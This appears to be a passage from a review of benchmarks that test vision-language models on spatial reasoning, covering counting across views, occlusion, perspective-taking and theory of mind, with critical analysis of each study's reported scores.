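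Suhas and colleagues asked four of the open models to count each image separately, and compared those counts with the total each model gave for the pair. On complementary pairs, all four models gave a total that matched the larger count more often than the sum of the two. For InternVL3.5-38B, the total matched the larger count 51% of the time and the sum 11% of the time. The gap was narrower for Gemma 4, at 34% to 17.5%. In the meeting-room example, the typical wrong answer would therefore be four rather than seven, the sum of the two views.

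Part of the drop on complementary pairs occurs because their totals are harder to guess. Without any images, Qwen3-VL-32B got 37.5% of the totals right when both views showed the same objects, but only 7.0% for complementary pairs. If those scores represent what it can guess, it used the images to correctly answer (70.0 − 37.5)/62.5 = 52% of the remaining questions in the first case and (34.0 − 7.0)/93.0 = 29% in the second. The same calculation gives 53% and 13% for InternVL3.5-38B. A substantial gap therefore remains after accounting for guessing. Complementary scenes may also contain more objects, which would make them harder to count even in a single image.

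The version of Qwen3-VL-32B that reasons at length before answering scored 26.5% on complementary pairs, compared with 34.0% for the ordinary version. It also did worse on the other pairs.

In another task, the researchers inserted an object into one image of a pair and asked models whether the two images could show the same scene. The images contradicted each other if both cameras should have been able to see that spot, and were compatible if only one could. The 12 models scored between 47.0% and 55.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Yet GPT-5.5 scored 92.7% on the same kind of image pair when asked which of two objects was nearer to a third. So a model can judge distances well from two images without reliably working out which objects should appear in both.

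### Partly visible objects in larger sets of views

In *SpatialMosaic*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) extended the count to between two and five images that overlap very little. They used real indoor and street scenes that had 3D scans. For each image, they calculated the share of an object's scanned points that lay behind something nearer. The correct answer is the number of distinct objects for which that share is small enough in at least one image, so an object hidden from every camera does not count.

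Qwen3-VL-8B answered 66.8% of SpatialMosaic's four-option indoor counting questions correctly, the highest score among open models without special training. The researchers did not test closed models on these questions. People scored 70.0%, but on a sample of only 300 questions spread over 11 tasks. A smaller model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, scored 61.1% before training on SpatialMosaic questions and 87.3% afterwards.

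This training probably did not make the model better than people at seeing chairs. The model may have learned which numbers are common in the answers, or how much of an object has to show before the program counts it. The human test-takers had no such practice. Some answers are also doubtful. When reviewers checked 3,000 questions from all the tasks, they rejected 9% for problems such as ambiguous wording or objects too small to make out.

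The specially trained model's counting accuracy was clearly lower when the objects were not fully visible in every image. But the overall amount of occlusion and the overlap between images made little difference to counting, though both affected accuracy on questions about where things were. Lee and colleagues found that counting accuracy depended mainly on how many objects of the same kind there were and how they were distributed over the images, which agrees with Suhas and colleagues' results. A half-hidden chair is still recognisable as a chair, but when there are six similar chairs in four images, it is hard to tell which of them is the half-hidden one.

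### Images from two or three agents

MaRiO, a benchmark of mixed real and simulated images published by Redmond and colleagues in November 2026, shows a model two or three images of the same place, taken at the same moment by different agents. The model is not told where the agents are standing, and no agent appears in another's image, so the model has to work out how the views fit together from what they show. The 3,255 four-option questions use 1,371 pairs and 309 triplets of images and cover distance, relative position, changes of direction, navigation and occlusion.

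The 407 occlusion questions ask which objects particular agents can see and how many objects there are. In the counting questions, each wrong option is within two of the true number, so if a model misses an object or counts one twice, its wrong total may well be among the options. The paper gives no separate score for counting.

| | Occlusion (%) | All five tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 77.8 | 73.2 |
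| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6 | 45.2 |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 53.2 | 41–42 |
| Random choice | 26.5 | 23.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 23 models. The human score for occlusion comes from only 22 questions, so its margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way. People outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro by about the same amount, so the size of the human advantage on this task is uncertain.

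Multiple-choice options help models considerably. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 44.4% to 25.0% when 108 of the occlusion questions had eight options instead of four. Chance accuracy fell by less, from 25% to 12.5%, so fewer lucky guesses don't explain the whole drop. Some open models also scored above chance on some tasks without seeing the images.

Nearly all the models did worse with three agents than with two. The arithmetic of the meeting room suggests why. Suppose a third camera shows chairs C, E and F. It shares one chair with the first camera and two with the second, and chair C appears in all three images. The total is now:

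3 + 4 + 3 − 2 − 1 − 2 + 1 = 6

The three subtractions remove the chairs that each pair of cameras shares. Chair C has then been added three times and subtracted three times, so the last term adds it back. A third image raises the number of pairwise comparisons from one to three, and a single mistaken match can change the total.

However, the largest drops were in navigation and changes of direction, and only 41 of the occlusion questions involve three agents. The comparison also uses different questions for pairs and triplets, so something other than the number of agents could contribute to the drops. Suhas and colleagues ran a more controlled test by asking the same counting questions with two to six images, all of which showed every object. For all four models, accuracy rose at first but peaked before the sixth image. Another view can therefore help a model that overlooked something, but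 it also adds more objects to match.

Redmond and colleagues next looked at shared landmarks, which are fixed things such as a window or a sofa that appear in more than one agent's image. Accuracy rose with the number of shared landmarks, peaked at six to nine, and fell at ten or more. With three agents, both the peak and the fall were more pronounced. The researchers propose that a few landmarks show how the views line up, while many create several plausible matches.

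This explanation is reasonable, but the landmarks were not varied experimentally. A scene with ten shared landmarks is likely to be more cluttered, and clutter alone could lower accuracy. The explanation also depends on whether the landmarks look alike, since ten different pieces of furniture should make views easier to align, while ten identical chairs could make them harder to align. Lee and colleagues found that counts get worse with more objects of the same kind, which supports the idea that lookalikes cause the errors. A direct test would keep the number of landmarks fixed and change only how similar they are.

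## Can models work out what another observer can see?

Current models can often work out what another observer sees, but much less reliably than they name objects. In a test from late November 2026, four models had to pick the object that a second agent could see. The best was right in 82% of scenes and the weakest in 53%, while guessing would give 25%. Scores were lower on questions about objects that furniture might hide from the second agent. One model did much better when it was given the home's layout as text, but it still made many mistakes about what the second agent would believe.

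### Visible, hidden and never seen

The test is *SpatialToM*, the simulated-home benchmark that takes its visibility labels from the second agent's camera. Agent *i* supplies the images that the model receives, and agent *j* is the one whose view the model has to infer. The 1,172 questions cover 14 tasks, from what *j* can see to what *j* knows and what *i* should do as a result. Three of the tasks ask Level 1 questions, each with four options:

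- **Visibility (73 questions).** Which object can *j* clearly see right now? In the published example, the options are a television, a coffee table, a TV stand and a chair, and *j* can see only the TV stand.
- **Occlusion (66 questions).** Which object can *j* not see? In the example, *j* can see a glass, a book and a table lamp, but something nearer hides the coffee pot. Other questions in this task ask for the one visible object among some that are blocked and some that are outside *j*'s field of view.
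- **Tracking (63 questions).** Three, four or six pictures show *j* moving and turning. Which object did *j* not see at any of those moments? Suppose *j* faces a sofa and a lamp, then turns to a bookcase, and has the television behind it throughout. The answer is the television.

In *SpatialToM*'s visibility questions, agent *i* can identify all four candidate objects. If only the correct one appeared in *i*'s picture, a model could answer just by naming what it saw. Because all four appear, neither recognition nor *i*'s own view favours any of them, and a completely egocentric model would score about 25%. In the toy-monkey test, by contrast, one option showed the camera's own view, so egocentric models scored below chance. *SpatialToM*'s visibility scores can show that a model fails, but not that it fails by substituting *i*'s view for *j*'s.

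These are the percentages correct when each model answered directly from the images:

| | Visibility | Occlusion | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.2 | 71.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.3 | 65.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.9 | 45.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.4 | 48.5 | 42.9 |
| Chance level | 25 | 25 | 25 |

With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about 9 to 12 percentage points. Gemini's lead over GPT-6 is only four or five questions per task, so it could be luck. Across all 202 questions, Gemini got 73% right, GPT-6 66%, and Qwen and Claude 49% each, so the gap between the two stronger models and the two weaker ones is real.

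All four models did best on visibility and worst on tracking. A model can answer some visibility questions from *j*'s facing direction alone, because an object behind *j* is out of view regardless of the furniture. Facing direction is not enough when the question asks for a blocked object, which always lies within *j*'s field of view. The tracking questions also require memory. Of the four candidates, *j* can see one at the last moment, saw two earlier, and never saw the fourth. A model that judged the last picture perfectly but ignored the others could rule out only one candidate, and guessing among the other three would make it right a third of the time. Claude's and Qwen's tracking scores are not clearly better than that.

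The paper gives no human scores for the separate tasks. On a sample of 70 questions, five from each of the 14 tasks, the benchmark's authors answered 93.6% correctly, compared with 71.4% for Gemini and 61.4% for GPT-6. Other people might score lower, because the authors knew how the benchmark worked.

### Giving the model the scene in writing

One condition tested whether notes help models keep track of who can see what. Each model first built its own scene graph, which also recorded what each agent could see or believed, and then answered using both the graph and the original images. Occlusion scores fell for all four models, by only one question out of 66 for Gemini, Claude and Qwen, and by six for GPT-6. On the visibility task, Claude got seven more questions right with the graph and Qwen got six fewer, so the graph had no consistent effect on Level 1 judgements.

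The researchers found that mistakes about visibility stayed in the models' notes from one update to the next. That could explain errors in tracking, where the model updates its notes after each picture. But in the occlusion task, the model builds its graph only once, so a mistake in the graph can do harm only by leading the model to a wrong final answer.

A stronger intervention is to give the model correct information. The researchers took 20 questions from each task, 280 in all, and gave GPT-6 Astra written records of the home: where every object was at the start, where each camera was and which way it pointed, and what the agents did. The records replaced any video, but the model kept the still pictures, so on visibility and occlusion questions it had the picture and the records together. The records did not state what *j* could see or what *j* believed. These are the percentages correct:

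| | Images or video | With full records |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 75 | 95 |
| Occlusion | 65 | 85 |
| Tracking | 55 | 90 |
| What *j* has seen or remembers | 60 | 85 |
| What *j* believes after an object moves | 25 | 45 |
| Which of two objects *j* means | 50 | 50 |
| All 14 tasks | 61.1 | 87.1 |

On the three Level 1 tasks together, GPT-6 answered 39 of 60 questions correctly from images and 54 with the records, which let it calculate *j*'s view much as in the floor-plan example. Since it usually succeeded with the records, an inability to reason about lines of sight cannot explain most of its errors from images. More likely, it didn't recover the layout accurately enough from the pictures.

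However, the test does not cleanly separate perception from reasoning. The records contain exact positions that even a careful viewer can only estimate from *i*'s picture. The high human score suggests that the pictures usually contain enough information, but exact numbers also make the reasoning easier, since a model can do arithmetic instead of having to visualize the room. The records also supply all the facts at once, so the improvement could come from knowing which way *j* faces, how far away the objects are, or where an obstacle stands. Adding these facts one at a time would show which ones the model had missed. The researchers ran this test on only one model, and Claude or Qwen might gain less.

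### Judging visibility from facing direction alone

Prunty and colleagues tested a simpler case in March 2026, with no obstacles. In their pictures of a figure seen from above, the symbol on the floor is either in front of the figure, within a 60-degree cone, or behind its back. The model has to say whether the person can see the symbol, so guessing gives 50%. The columns show the angle between the figure's facing direction and the viewer's, and the scores are percentages:

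| | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 99 | 81 | 83 | 98 |
| o3 | 77 | 79 | 77 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 67 | 74 | 78 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40 | 60 | 68 | 74 |

These OpenAI models date from 2024 and early 2025, more than a year before those in *SpatialToM*. With 3,000 pictures, most of the differences between columns are too large to be chance. o4-mini was almost perfect when the figure faced the same way as the viewer or the opposite way, but was wrong on nearly a fifth of the pictures when the figure faced sideways. If a model traced a line from the figure to the symbol, the figure's angle should make little difference, as was the case for people making Level 1 judgements. o4-mini's accuracy also fell more for figures facing right than for those facing left. A problem with tracing lines of sight would not produce that difference, so o4-mini may have misread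 the picture.

The control question supports this explanation. It asked which of four colours the wall in front of the figure was. Accuracy ranged from 44% for GPT-4o-mini to 80% for o3, even with the arrow marking the line of sight and after the researchers removed pictures in which the figure faced a corner. Judging whether something is in front of the figure or behind it needs only a rough idea of the direction the figure faces, which is why o4-mini could score 77% on the wall question and up to 99% on visibility.

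Misread directions don't explain all the results. Prunty and colleagues also asked whether the symbol was in front of or behind the figure. The figure can see the symbol only when the symbol is in front, so both questions depend on the same fact. GPT-4o-mini scored between 52% and 57% on this version at every angle, while its visibility score rose from 40% to 74%. It must have been using something other than the figure's line of sight for at least one of the questions. The flat scores for o3 are hard to interpret because it often gave neither permitted answer.

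Models also have trouble judging which way people are facing in video. In *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (Zhou and Kong, 2026), the model receives a video from a camera worn by person A and has to predict where person B thinks A is. Gemini 2.5 Pro first had to choose which of four sides of B's head faced the camera, and it was right 59.7% of the time. This choice nearly determines the final answer, because if the front left of B's head faces A, then A is to B's front left.

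A Gemini model that answered the whole question in one step scored 34.4% overall, with 55.7% when A and B could see each other and 21.2% when neither could see the other. Splitting the task into an observation step and an inference step raised the overall score to 50.7%. This is consistent with observation errors limiting the one-step score, but the inference step used a different model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, so the gain may not come from the split alone.

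### From seeing to knowing

An observer's knowledge depends on everything it has seen, including objects no longer in view. In one *SpatialToM* question, *j* looks at a coffee table and a wardrobe and then turns away, and the model has to say which objects *j* remembers but no longer sees. Scores on these knowledge questions ranged from 26.4% for Qwen to 60.9% for GPT-6. Guessing among the eight options would score 12.5%. More video frames did not help GPT-6, which got 60% of a 20-question sample right with either the full video input or one frame every two seconds. Giving it full records raised this to 85%, so most of its mistakes here probably also came from failing to work out information from the images.

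Questions about changed beliefs were much harder. In this task, *j* sees two bottles of the same kind in different places, and then *i* moves one of them. The model has to say where *j* now thinks a particular bottle is, such as the one that started on the left-hand desk. When *i* has moved that bottle, the correct answer depends on how much of the move *j* saw:

| Did *j* see the bottle leave? | What did *j* see afterwards? | What should *j* believe? |
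|---|---|---|
| Yes | Where that bottle went | It is in the new place |
| Yes | Not where it went | It has moved, but *j* doesn't know where |
| No | A bottle of the same kind arriving somewhere | Uncertain, because it could be either bottle |
| No | Nothing that suggests a move | It is still where it was |

The third case can mislead a model because agent *i* knows which bottle it moved, and the model has *i*'s video, but *j* cannot tell. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. On the full set of 70 questions, GPT-6 scored 22.9%, Claude 20.0% and Gemini 42.9%. On the smaller sample of 20 questions, full records raised GPT-6's score only from 25% to 45% (from five correct answers to nine). In 14 of those questions, *j* should have remained uncertain in some way, but GPT-6 preserved the uncertainty in only five and named a definite place in the other nine.

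GPT-6 was too certain in the previous task but too cautious in another, in which *j* explores partly out of *i*'s view, comes back and asks for "the toy" when *i* knows of two. The model has to work out from the time and distances whether *j* could have reached both toys. GPT-6 answered "unsure" to all 20 questions, with and without the full records, although half the questions had a definite answer. Better information about the room did not correct either error, which points to difficulty in reasoning about *j*'s limited knowledge.

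The difficulty varies among current models. When Gemini kept a running prose summary of what each agent had seen, its score on the 70 questions about changed beliefs rose from 42.9% to 71.4%. GPT-6 stayed at 21.4% with the same method. The summaries also gave each model extra calls to work on the problem, so Gemini's gain may come partly from more reasoning.

### From knowing to acting

A model that can say what a partner has seen may still not use that information when it plans. *SpatialToM* uses a pair of videos in which agent *i* sees two objects go into separate cabinets. Agent *j* sees only one placement, a different one in each video. Each agent must then fetch one object, at the same time and without communicating. A stated rule sends *j* to the object it saw, so *i* should go to the other cabinet.

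When asked separately, GPT-6 Astra located both objects and correctly predicted where *j* would go in each video. But when asked for a plan, it sent *i* to the same cabinet both times, so in one video both agents would have gone for the same object. This is a single pair of videos, and nobody ran the plans in the simulator. The model did better on a related four-option task where the question drew attention to *j*'s choice. It had to predict which bottle *j* would take and then choose a different one for *i*, and it got 71.1% of 45 questions right.

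*EnactToM* (2026) reports a similar gap on a larger scale, in household tasks where agents have different information and limited communication. On its hard set, seven leading models averaged 45.0% on direct questions about beliefs, but all scored zero on task completion. The researchers traced 93% of the failures they examined to poor coordination, such as withholding information that a partner needed. But a household task can go wrong in many more ways than a single question, so the difference between the two scores overstates how often models had the right belief and failed to act on it.

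The Director Task gives a more direct comparison because the action is a single choice. In Prunty and colleagues' text version, the grid showed what the director could see, so the models did not have to work it out. Excluding requests that depended on the director's left and right, the four models chose correctly 95% of the time when no hidden object fitted the request and 42% of the time when one did.

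*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the two steps separately, using pictures of blocks on a table with a partition hiding one block from the director. Nine models correctly listed the blocks the director could see in 71.3% of cases. When the director asked them to move a block, such as the largest one, they chose correctly in 12.0% of cases. Gemini 3.0 Pro chose correctly in all 12 scenes, while seven of the other eight models did so in none. Asking the models which blocks were visible before asking for the move raised their average accuracy on the move to 59.3%.

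The researchers retested seven models without the partition, and all seven chose correctly in all 12 scenes. They could therefore judge size and follow the instruction. But with no partition, the correct block was the largest or smallest in the model's own view, so a model that used only its own view would also pass this control.

Results from Guo and colleagues cast doubt on whether these failures show an inability to use another person's view. When they did not ask about visibility first, GPT-5.5 chose the correct block in 93% of replies, compared with none of 12 scenes in the earlier study. The cause of this difference is unclear because their prompt explained when the director could see a block, and the scenes and labels also differed. Asking about visibility first made choices worse in their study but better in the earlier one. Six GPT models chose the hidden block less often, by 12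 to 76 percentage points, when the request was reworded to ask which block the director *wanted* moved.

After answering the visibility question, Qwen3.8-27B wrongly chose the hidden block in 334 of 800 replies. The researchers could read the model's reasoning, which stated in 318 of those 334 replies that the director could not see the block. In these replies, the model had worked out the director's view but often took "the largest block" to mean the largest block in its own view.

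GPT-6 Astra, the model that planned badly in the cabinet videos, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies, even when the visibility question came first. So it can act on another observer's view when the scene is simple and the prompt explains what that observer can see. In the cabinet videos, it had to infer without being told that *j*'s view mattered to its plan, and one pair of videos is too few to show how often it fails to do this.

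## Can models describe a scene from somewhere else?

Most models from 2025 and earlier scored near chance when asked what was to another observer's left or right, in front of them or behind them. Newer models vary widely. On *SpatialToM*'s questions about directions in another agent's frame of reference, Gemini 4 Argon scored 84%, GPT-6 Astra 77%, Claude Opus 5.5 56% and Qwen3.8-27B 34%. The tests that best separate the possible causes used older models, so they are better evidence of where the difficulty lies than of how large it is today.

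### Three steps from one frame to another

*LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an observer's frame as an origin at the observer's position and axes pointing to the observer's front, left and up. An example from ViewSpatial-Bench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, shows how to use such a frame. Seen from above, a bookshelf is at (1.2, 0.5), a window at (1.2, 3.5) and a sofa at (3.2, 1.5). Where is the sofa for someone who stands at the bookshelf and faces the window?

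1. **Find the observer's position.** The observer is at (1.2, 0.5), so the sofa's offset from the observer is (2.0, 1.0).
2. **Find the facing direction.** The window's offset is (0, 3.0). Scaled to a length of 1, the facing direction is (0, 1).
3. **Re-express the target's position.** For an offset (*a*, *b*) and a facing direction (*p*, *q*), the forward distance is *ap* + *bq* and the rightward distance is *aq* − *bp*. The sofa is therefore 1.0 ahead and 2.0 to the right, which is 63.4 degrees clockwise from straight ahead.

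In the benchmark, any angle between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees counts as "front-right", so that is the correct answer. If the sofa's second coordinate were 1.3 instead of 1.5, the angle would be 68.2 degrees and the answer would be "right".

An error in any step can change the answer. If a model gets the position right but has the observer facing along (1, 0), it places the sofa 2.0 ahead and 1.0 to the left, or "front-left". If it skips the change of frame and answers from the view of a camera near the window, looking back at the bookshelf, it places the sofa on the "left". Both answers are among the wrong options for this question.

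### A card seen from the other side

FlipSet, the toy-monkey test from *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (February 2026), makes the first two steps easy, because the observer is always opposite the camera. Each of the 103 models answered 336 questions about 28 cards. All were openly available models, so the leading commercial ones are missing. This is how the answers were distributed:

| Type of answer | Example for a card reading "81" | Share of all answers (%) |
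|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 8.96 |
| Camera's view | 81 | 75.88 |
| Resembles the correct answer | 78 | 8.29 |
| Unrelated | 87 | 5.30 |
| No valid answer | – | 1.57 |

91.3% of the models scored below the chance level of 25%. The median score was 5.4% and the best was 33.9%. Egocentric answers made up 75.88% of all answers and about 83% of the errors. The paper's abstract describes the 75.88% as a share of errors, but it is one of five shares that add up to 100% only when correct answers are included.

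The median model answered 18 of the 336 questions correctly, or about 5%. Random guessing would give about 84 correct answers, and almost never fewer than 60. A score near 25% could mean that a model could not read the card, did not understand the question or was guessing, but none of these would lower its score to 5%. To score that low, a model must consistently avoid the correct option, so it must be reading the card and choosing on some regular basis. That basis was the camera's view, which models chose nine times as often as the string that resembled the correct answer.

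This regular choice doesn't prove that the models ignored the monkey. Because the card stands upright, a real observer behind it would see blank paper, or mirror writing if the print showed through. The options don't include a blank card, and a model could take the question to mean "What is printed on the card?" DeepSeek-VL2's explanation was that the monkey was looking at the back of the card but the number stayed the same. The paper gives no human scores, so it is unclear how people would interpret the scene.

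The researchers also tested the two component skills separately on 24 models, using the same pictures. Models averaged 90.4% when asked whether the monkey's view differed from the camera's, 26.1% when asked to rotate the text without reference to the monkey, and 10.3% on the full task. A model that combined the two skills without loss should have a full-task score roughly equal to the product of its component scores. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 100% on recognising that the views differ and 50.5% on rotation, so its predicted full-task score was 50.5%, but it scored 33.9%. Because 22 of the 24 models scored below their predictions, the researchers conclude that models have both skills but fail to combine them.

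However, this calculation counts lucky guesses on the rotation test as skill. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL-72B could rotate 34% of the strings and guessed among four options for the rest. It would score 34% + 66%/4 = 50.5% on the rotation test. If it gave the camera's view in the full task whenever it couldn't rotate the string, it would score 34% there, almost exactly its actual result. The same calculation for InternVL2.5-38B gives 35%, and it scored 31%. For these two models, weak rotation and a preference for the camera's view explain nearly all of the shortfall, so a failure to combine skills can account for little of it. Across the 24 models, scores on the full task rose with rotation scores (a correlation of 0.75) but were unrelated to how well models recognised that the views differ (0.01).

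Written reasoning from OpenFlamingo-9B shows how a rotation can go wrong. For a card reading "nod", the model correctly rotated each letter to get u, o and p, but left them in their original order, so it answered "uop" instead of "pou".

### Directions from the camera and from someone else

ViewSpatial-Bench, from May 2025, has 5,700 questions about indoor scans and photographs of people. Its abstract reports that models do worse from a person's viewpoint than from the camera's, but its results show the reverse, with averages of 35.7% and 33.2%. GPT-4o scored 35.0% overall, where guessing would give 26.3%. The five tasks differ so much that the two averages hide most of what happened. These are the average scores of the 11 models that had no special training:

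| Question | Whose frame | Average (%) | Chance level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is one object relative to another? | camera | 38.9 | 25.2 |
| Which way is a person facing? | camera | 25.6 | 26.1 |
| Where is something relative to a person in the picture? | that person | 36.6 | 31.1 |
| Which way is a person looking? | that person | 42.6 | 24.6 |
| Where is an object from an imagined position? | imagined observer | 26.5 | 26.3 |

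On questions about where things are, models scored 14 percentage points above chance from the camera's viewpoint and 5 or 6 points above chance from a pictured person's viewpoint. Better performance from the camera's viewpoint is expected, although the two tasks use different images. On questions like the bookshelf example, models did no better than chance. The average for person-based tasks is high mainly because of the question about where someone is looking. Li and colleagues calculated those answers from the angle between the head and the body, so a model can compare the directions of the head and body in the picture without working out the whole scene from the person's viewpoint.

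A small Qwen2.5-VL model improved from 35.9% to 82.1% on this benchmark after training on about 43,000 questions generated in a similar way. On a separate set of 50 scenes, it improved only from 22% to 34%, so much of the gain may be specific to the types of questions in the benchmark.

The gap between frames is much larger in SCOPE, a benchmark of 20,144 questions by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Spatial Consistency across Perspectives and Viewpoints in Large Vision-Language Models*. It shows 939 scenes from eight camera positions, 45 degrees apart. A typical question asks where a box is from a dog's perspective. The correct answer is the same in all eight images because neither the dog nor the box moves, whereas the answer in the camera's frame changes each time. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. These are the percentages correct for four of the 26 models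 and for people, who answered a sample of the questions:

| | Camera's frame | Another observer's frame |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 89.6 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.9 | 22.4 |
| RoboBrain-32B | 87.4 | 25.5 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 78.9 | 25.5 |
| People | 97.7 | 83.1 |

Larger models did better on questions in the camera's frame of reference but not on those in another observer's. Between its smallest and largest versions, InternVL2.5 improved from 44.3% to 78.9% on the camera questions but only from 25.0% to 25.5% on the observer questions.

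A model that always gives the direction that the camera sees would score about 25% here, the same as a model that guesses. Suppose the box is in front of the dog. Over the eight positions, the direction that the camera sees is exactly "front" once and halfway between "front" and a neighbouring option twice. The model would pick "front" in about one of those two halfway cases, so it would be right about two times in eight. SCOPE's overall scores, unlike FlipSet's, therefore can't distinguish egocentric answers from guesses. Since the models in the table usually got the camera's direction right, many of their wrong answers could be egocentric.

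Kim and colleagues found that models favour some directions over others. Weaker models almost never chose some of the eight directions, although the benchmark uses all of them about equally often. Many models also did worse on diagonal directions than on straight ones, and worse on front and behind than on left and right.

Models are also poor at updating directions after an imagined movement. In one question, the model must picture the point midway between a bicycle and a bin, rotate 90 degrees counter-clockwise around it, and say where the bicycle now is relative to the bin. GPT-5-mini scored 48.5% on such questions, while people scored 88.7%. When the questions also required taking another observer's perspective, every model scored close to chance, although people scored 90.0%.

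GPT-5-mini's most common error on quarter-turns was to rotate in the wrong direction, and it did better on half-turns. This may be partly because the question doesn't say what rotates. If a cup is to the right of a flower and the viewer walks a quarter-turn counter-clockwise, the cup ends up in front of the flower. If the objects turn counter-clockwise instead, the cup ends up behind it. After a half-turn, both readings give the same answer. Most people chose the intended reading, but a model that assumed the objects moved would get quarter-turns backwards and half-turns right.

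Kim and colleagues also measured how often a model's eight answers about a scene agreed with one another. GPT-5-mini's answers agreed in about 51% of scenes, and people's agreed in 87.5%. The paper takes the gap between GPT-5-mini's agreement and its accuracy of 89.6% as a sign of shortcuts, but this is weak evidence, because a model with the same accuracy and randomly scattered errors would get all eight views right in only 42% of scenes (0.896⁸).

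SCOPE and ViewSpatial-Bench report gaps of different sizes partly because they tested different models. The models in ViewSpatial-Bench were also weak in the camera's frame, which left little room for a gap. The type of question also matters. In another SCOPE task, which shows four views of a scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.7% when it had to find the object nearest to something behind a person, but 25.0% when it had to choose the view in which a camera-based statement was true. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model can answer the question about the person by matching objects across the images, without constructing the person's frame.

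### When the speaker's viewpoint is left unsaid

People seldom give their coordinates when they describe where something is. In POVBench, by Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Contextual Observer Grounding*, a speaker mentions having seen an object, such as a book to the left of the bed. The model has to point to where the book would be, although the book isn't in the picture. The benchmark has 813 examples, each in three versions:

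- **Inferred.** The speaker saw the book while replacing a bulb. The model gets up to 30 images from a robot's tour of the house and has to work out where the speaker was.
- **Stated.** The speaker was replacing the bulb in the floor lamp. The model gets the same images.
- **Given.** The model gets a single image from the speaker's position.

The error is the distance between the model's point and the correct point, as a fraction of the image's width:

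| Version | GPT-5.4 | MolmoPoint-8B | InternVL3-38B | Gemma-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 0.315 | 0.294 | 0.372 | 0.463 | 0.489 |
| Stated | 0.311 | 0.282 | 0.364 | 0.464 | 0.487 |
| Given | 0.189 | 0.237 | 0.232 | 0.367 | 0.434 |

These errors are large. If the correct points were spread evenly over the image, a model that always pointed to the centre would have an average error of about 0.38.

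Naming the lamp reduced the error by at most 0.012. Shirasaka and colleagues conclude that working out where the speaker was is not the only difficulty. This is reasonable, but a model that ignored the speaker's position would also gain nothing from being told it. Errors fell more when the model was given the speaker's view. In that version, however, the speaker's left is also the picture's left, so the model doesn't have to convert between them, and it no longer has to choose among 30 images. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to the viewpoint alone.

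Some of the remaining error comes from the scoring. Many places count as "left of the bed", but the benchmark accepts a single point, so it can record an error for a sensible answer. Some models also ignored the required coordinate range. A smaller test on video tours of two real houses avoided the single-point problem by having people judge the answers. No model succeeded more than half the time with the basic prompt, even with the speaker's view. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 29% of the Inferred cases, 21% of the Stated cases and 41% of the Given cases. Gemma-4, one of the weaker models in the simulated houses, did best in this test, at 41%, 38% and 47%. With only 34 cases per version, this reversal could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to rely much on the models' ranking.

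The researchers also tried to help Qwen3-VL-8B with the Inferred version. Marking only the speaker's position on the images raised its error from 0.372 to 0.398, while marking both the speaker and the bed (or other landmark) lowered it to 0.342. A prompt that had the model work through the observer's directions, the landmark and the target lowered the error to 0.294, but that average excludes the 15% of questions for which the model gave no usable answer.

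### Which step breaks

Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026), in *SPINBENCH*, tested the component skills more finely. SpinBench has 2,739 questions in 51 tasks, and the researchers gave them to 43 models. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing: 0 is chance level, 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than chance. With two options, 80% correct gives (80 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.6. These are the scores of the two models with the highest overall accuracy, and of people:

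| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the different object among four pictures | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Say which object is on the left or right | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Pick the picture of a car after a stated turn | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Pick the picture of a household item after a stated turn | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Say how two objects are arranged when seen from the back | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
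| Say how they are arranged when seen from the side | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| The same, with the starting arrangement described in words | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Pick the picture of a whole scene from another side | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Both models matched objects across views and read left and right from a picture about as well as people did, so weakness in these skills doesn't explain their failures. Their scores dropped when they had to rotate the scene, but only for some rotations. Seen from the back, the nearer object becomes the farther one, so a model can answer by swapping "nearer" and "farther." Swapping words doesn't work for a side view, which turns depth into left and right. If a meat can stands in front of a pudding box, someone looking from the left side sees the box on the left and the can on the right.

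If the starting arrangement is described in words, a model doesn't have to read it from the picture. This helped both models with side views, but they remained far below people, so much of the difficulty lies in the rotation itself. Some small models given this description failed even the view from the back. Four of them were right less than 10% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Scores that low are consistent with the models repeating the arrangement in the prompt.

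FlipSet requires turning the shapes and order of characters, which is harder than swapping "near" and "far", and it didn't include GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. These differences may explain why almost every model failed at its half-turns, despite the near-perfect scores for views from the back in the other benchmark. On both benchmarks, success depended on whether a shortcut existed. SCOPE's quarter-turns were also harder than its half-turns.

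A separate SpinBench task tests whether a model uses the requested perspective by showing a person's face before and after a turn and asking which way the person turned. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.94 when the question asked for the viewer's perspective and −0.66 when it asked for the person's own, which correspond to 97% and 17% correct. It evidently detected the turn but reported it from the viewer's perspective in both cases. GPT-5 was more balanced, at 0.63 and 0.55. People scored 0.25 for the viewer's perspective and 0.61 for the person's own, the opposite pattern to Gemini. Because people scored lower than both models on the viewer's version, it is a poor measure of an easy, default ability.

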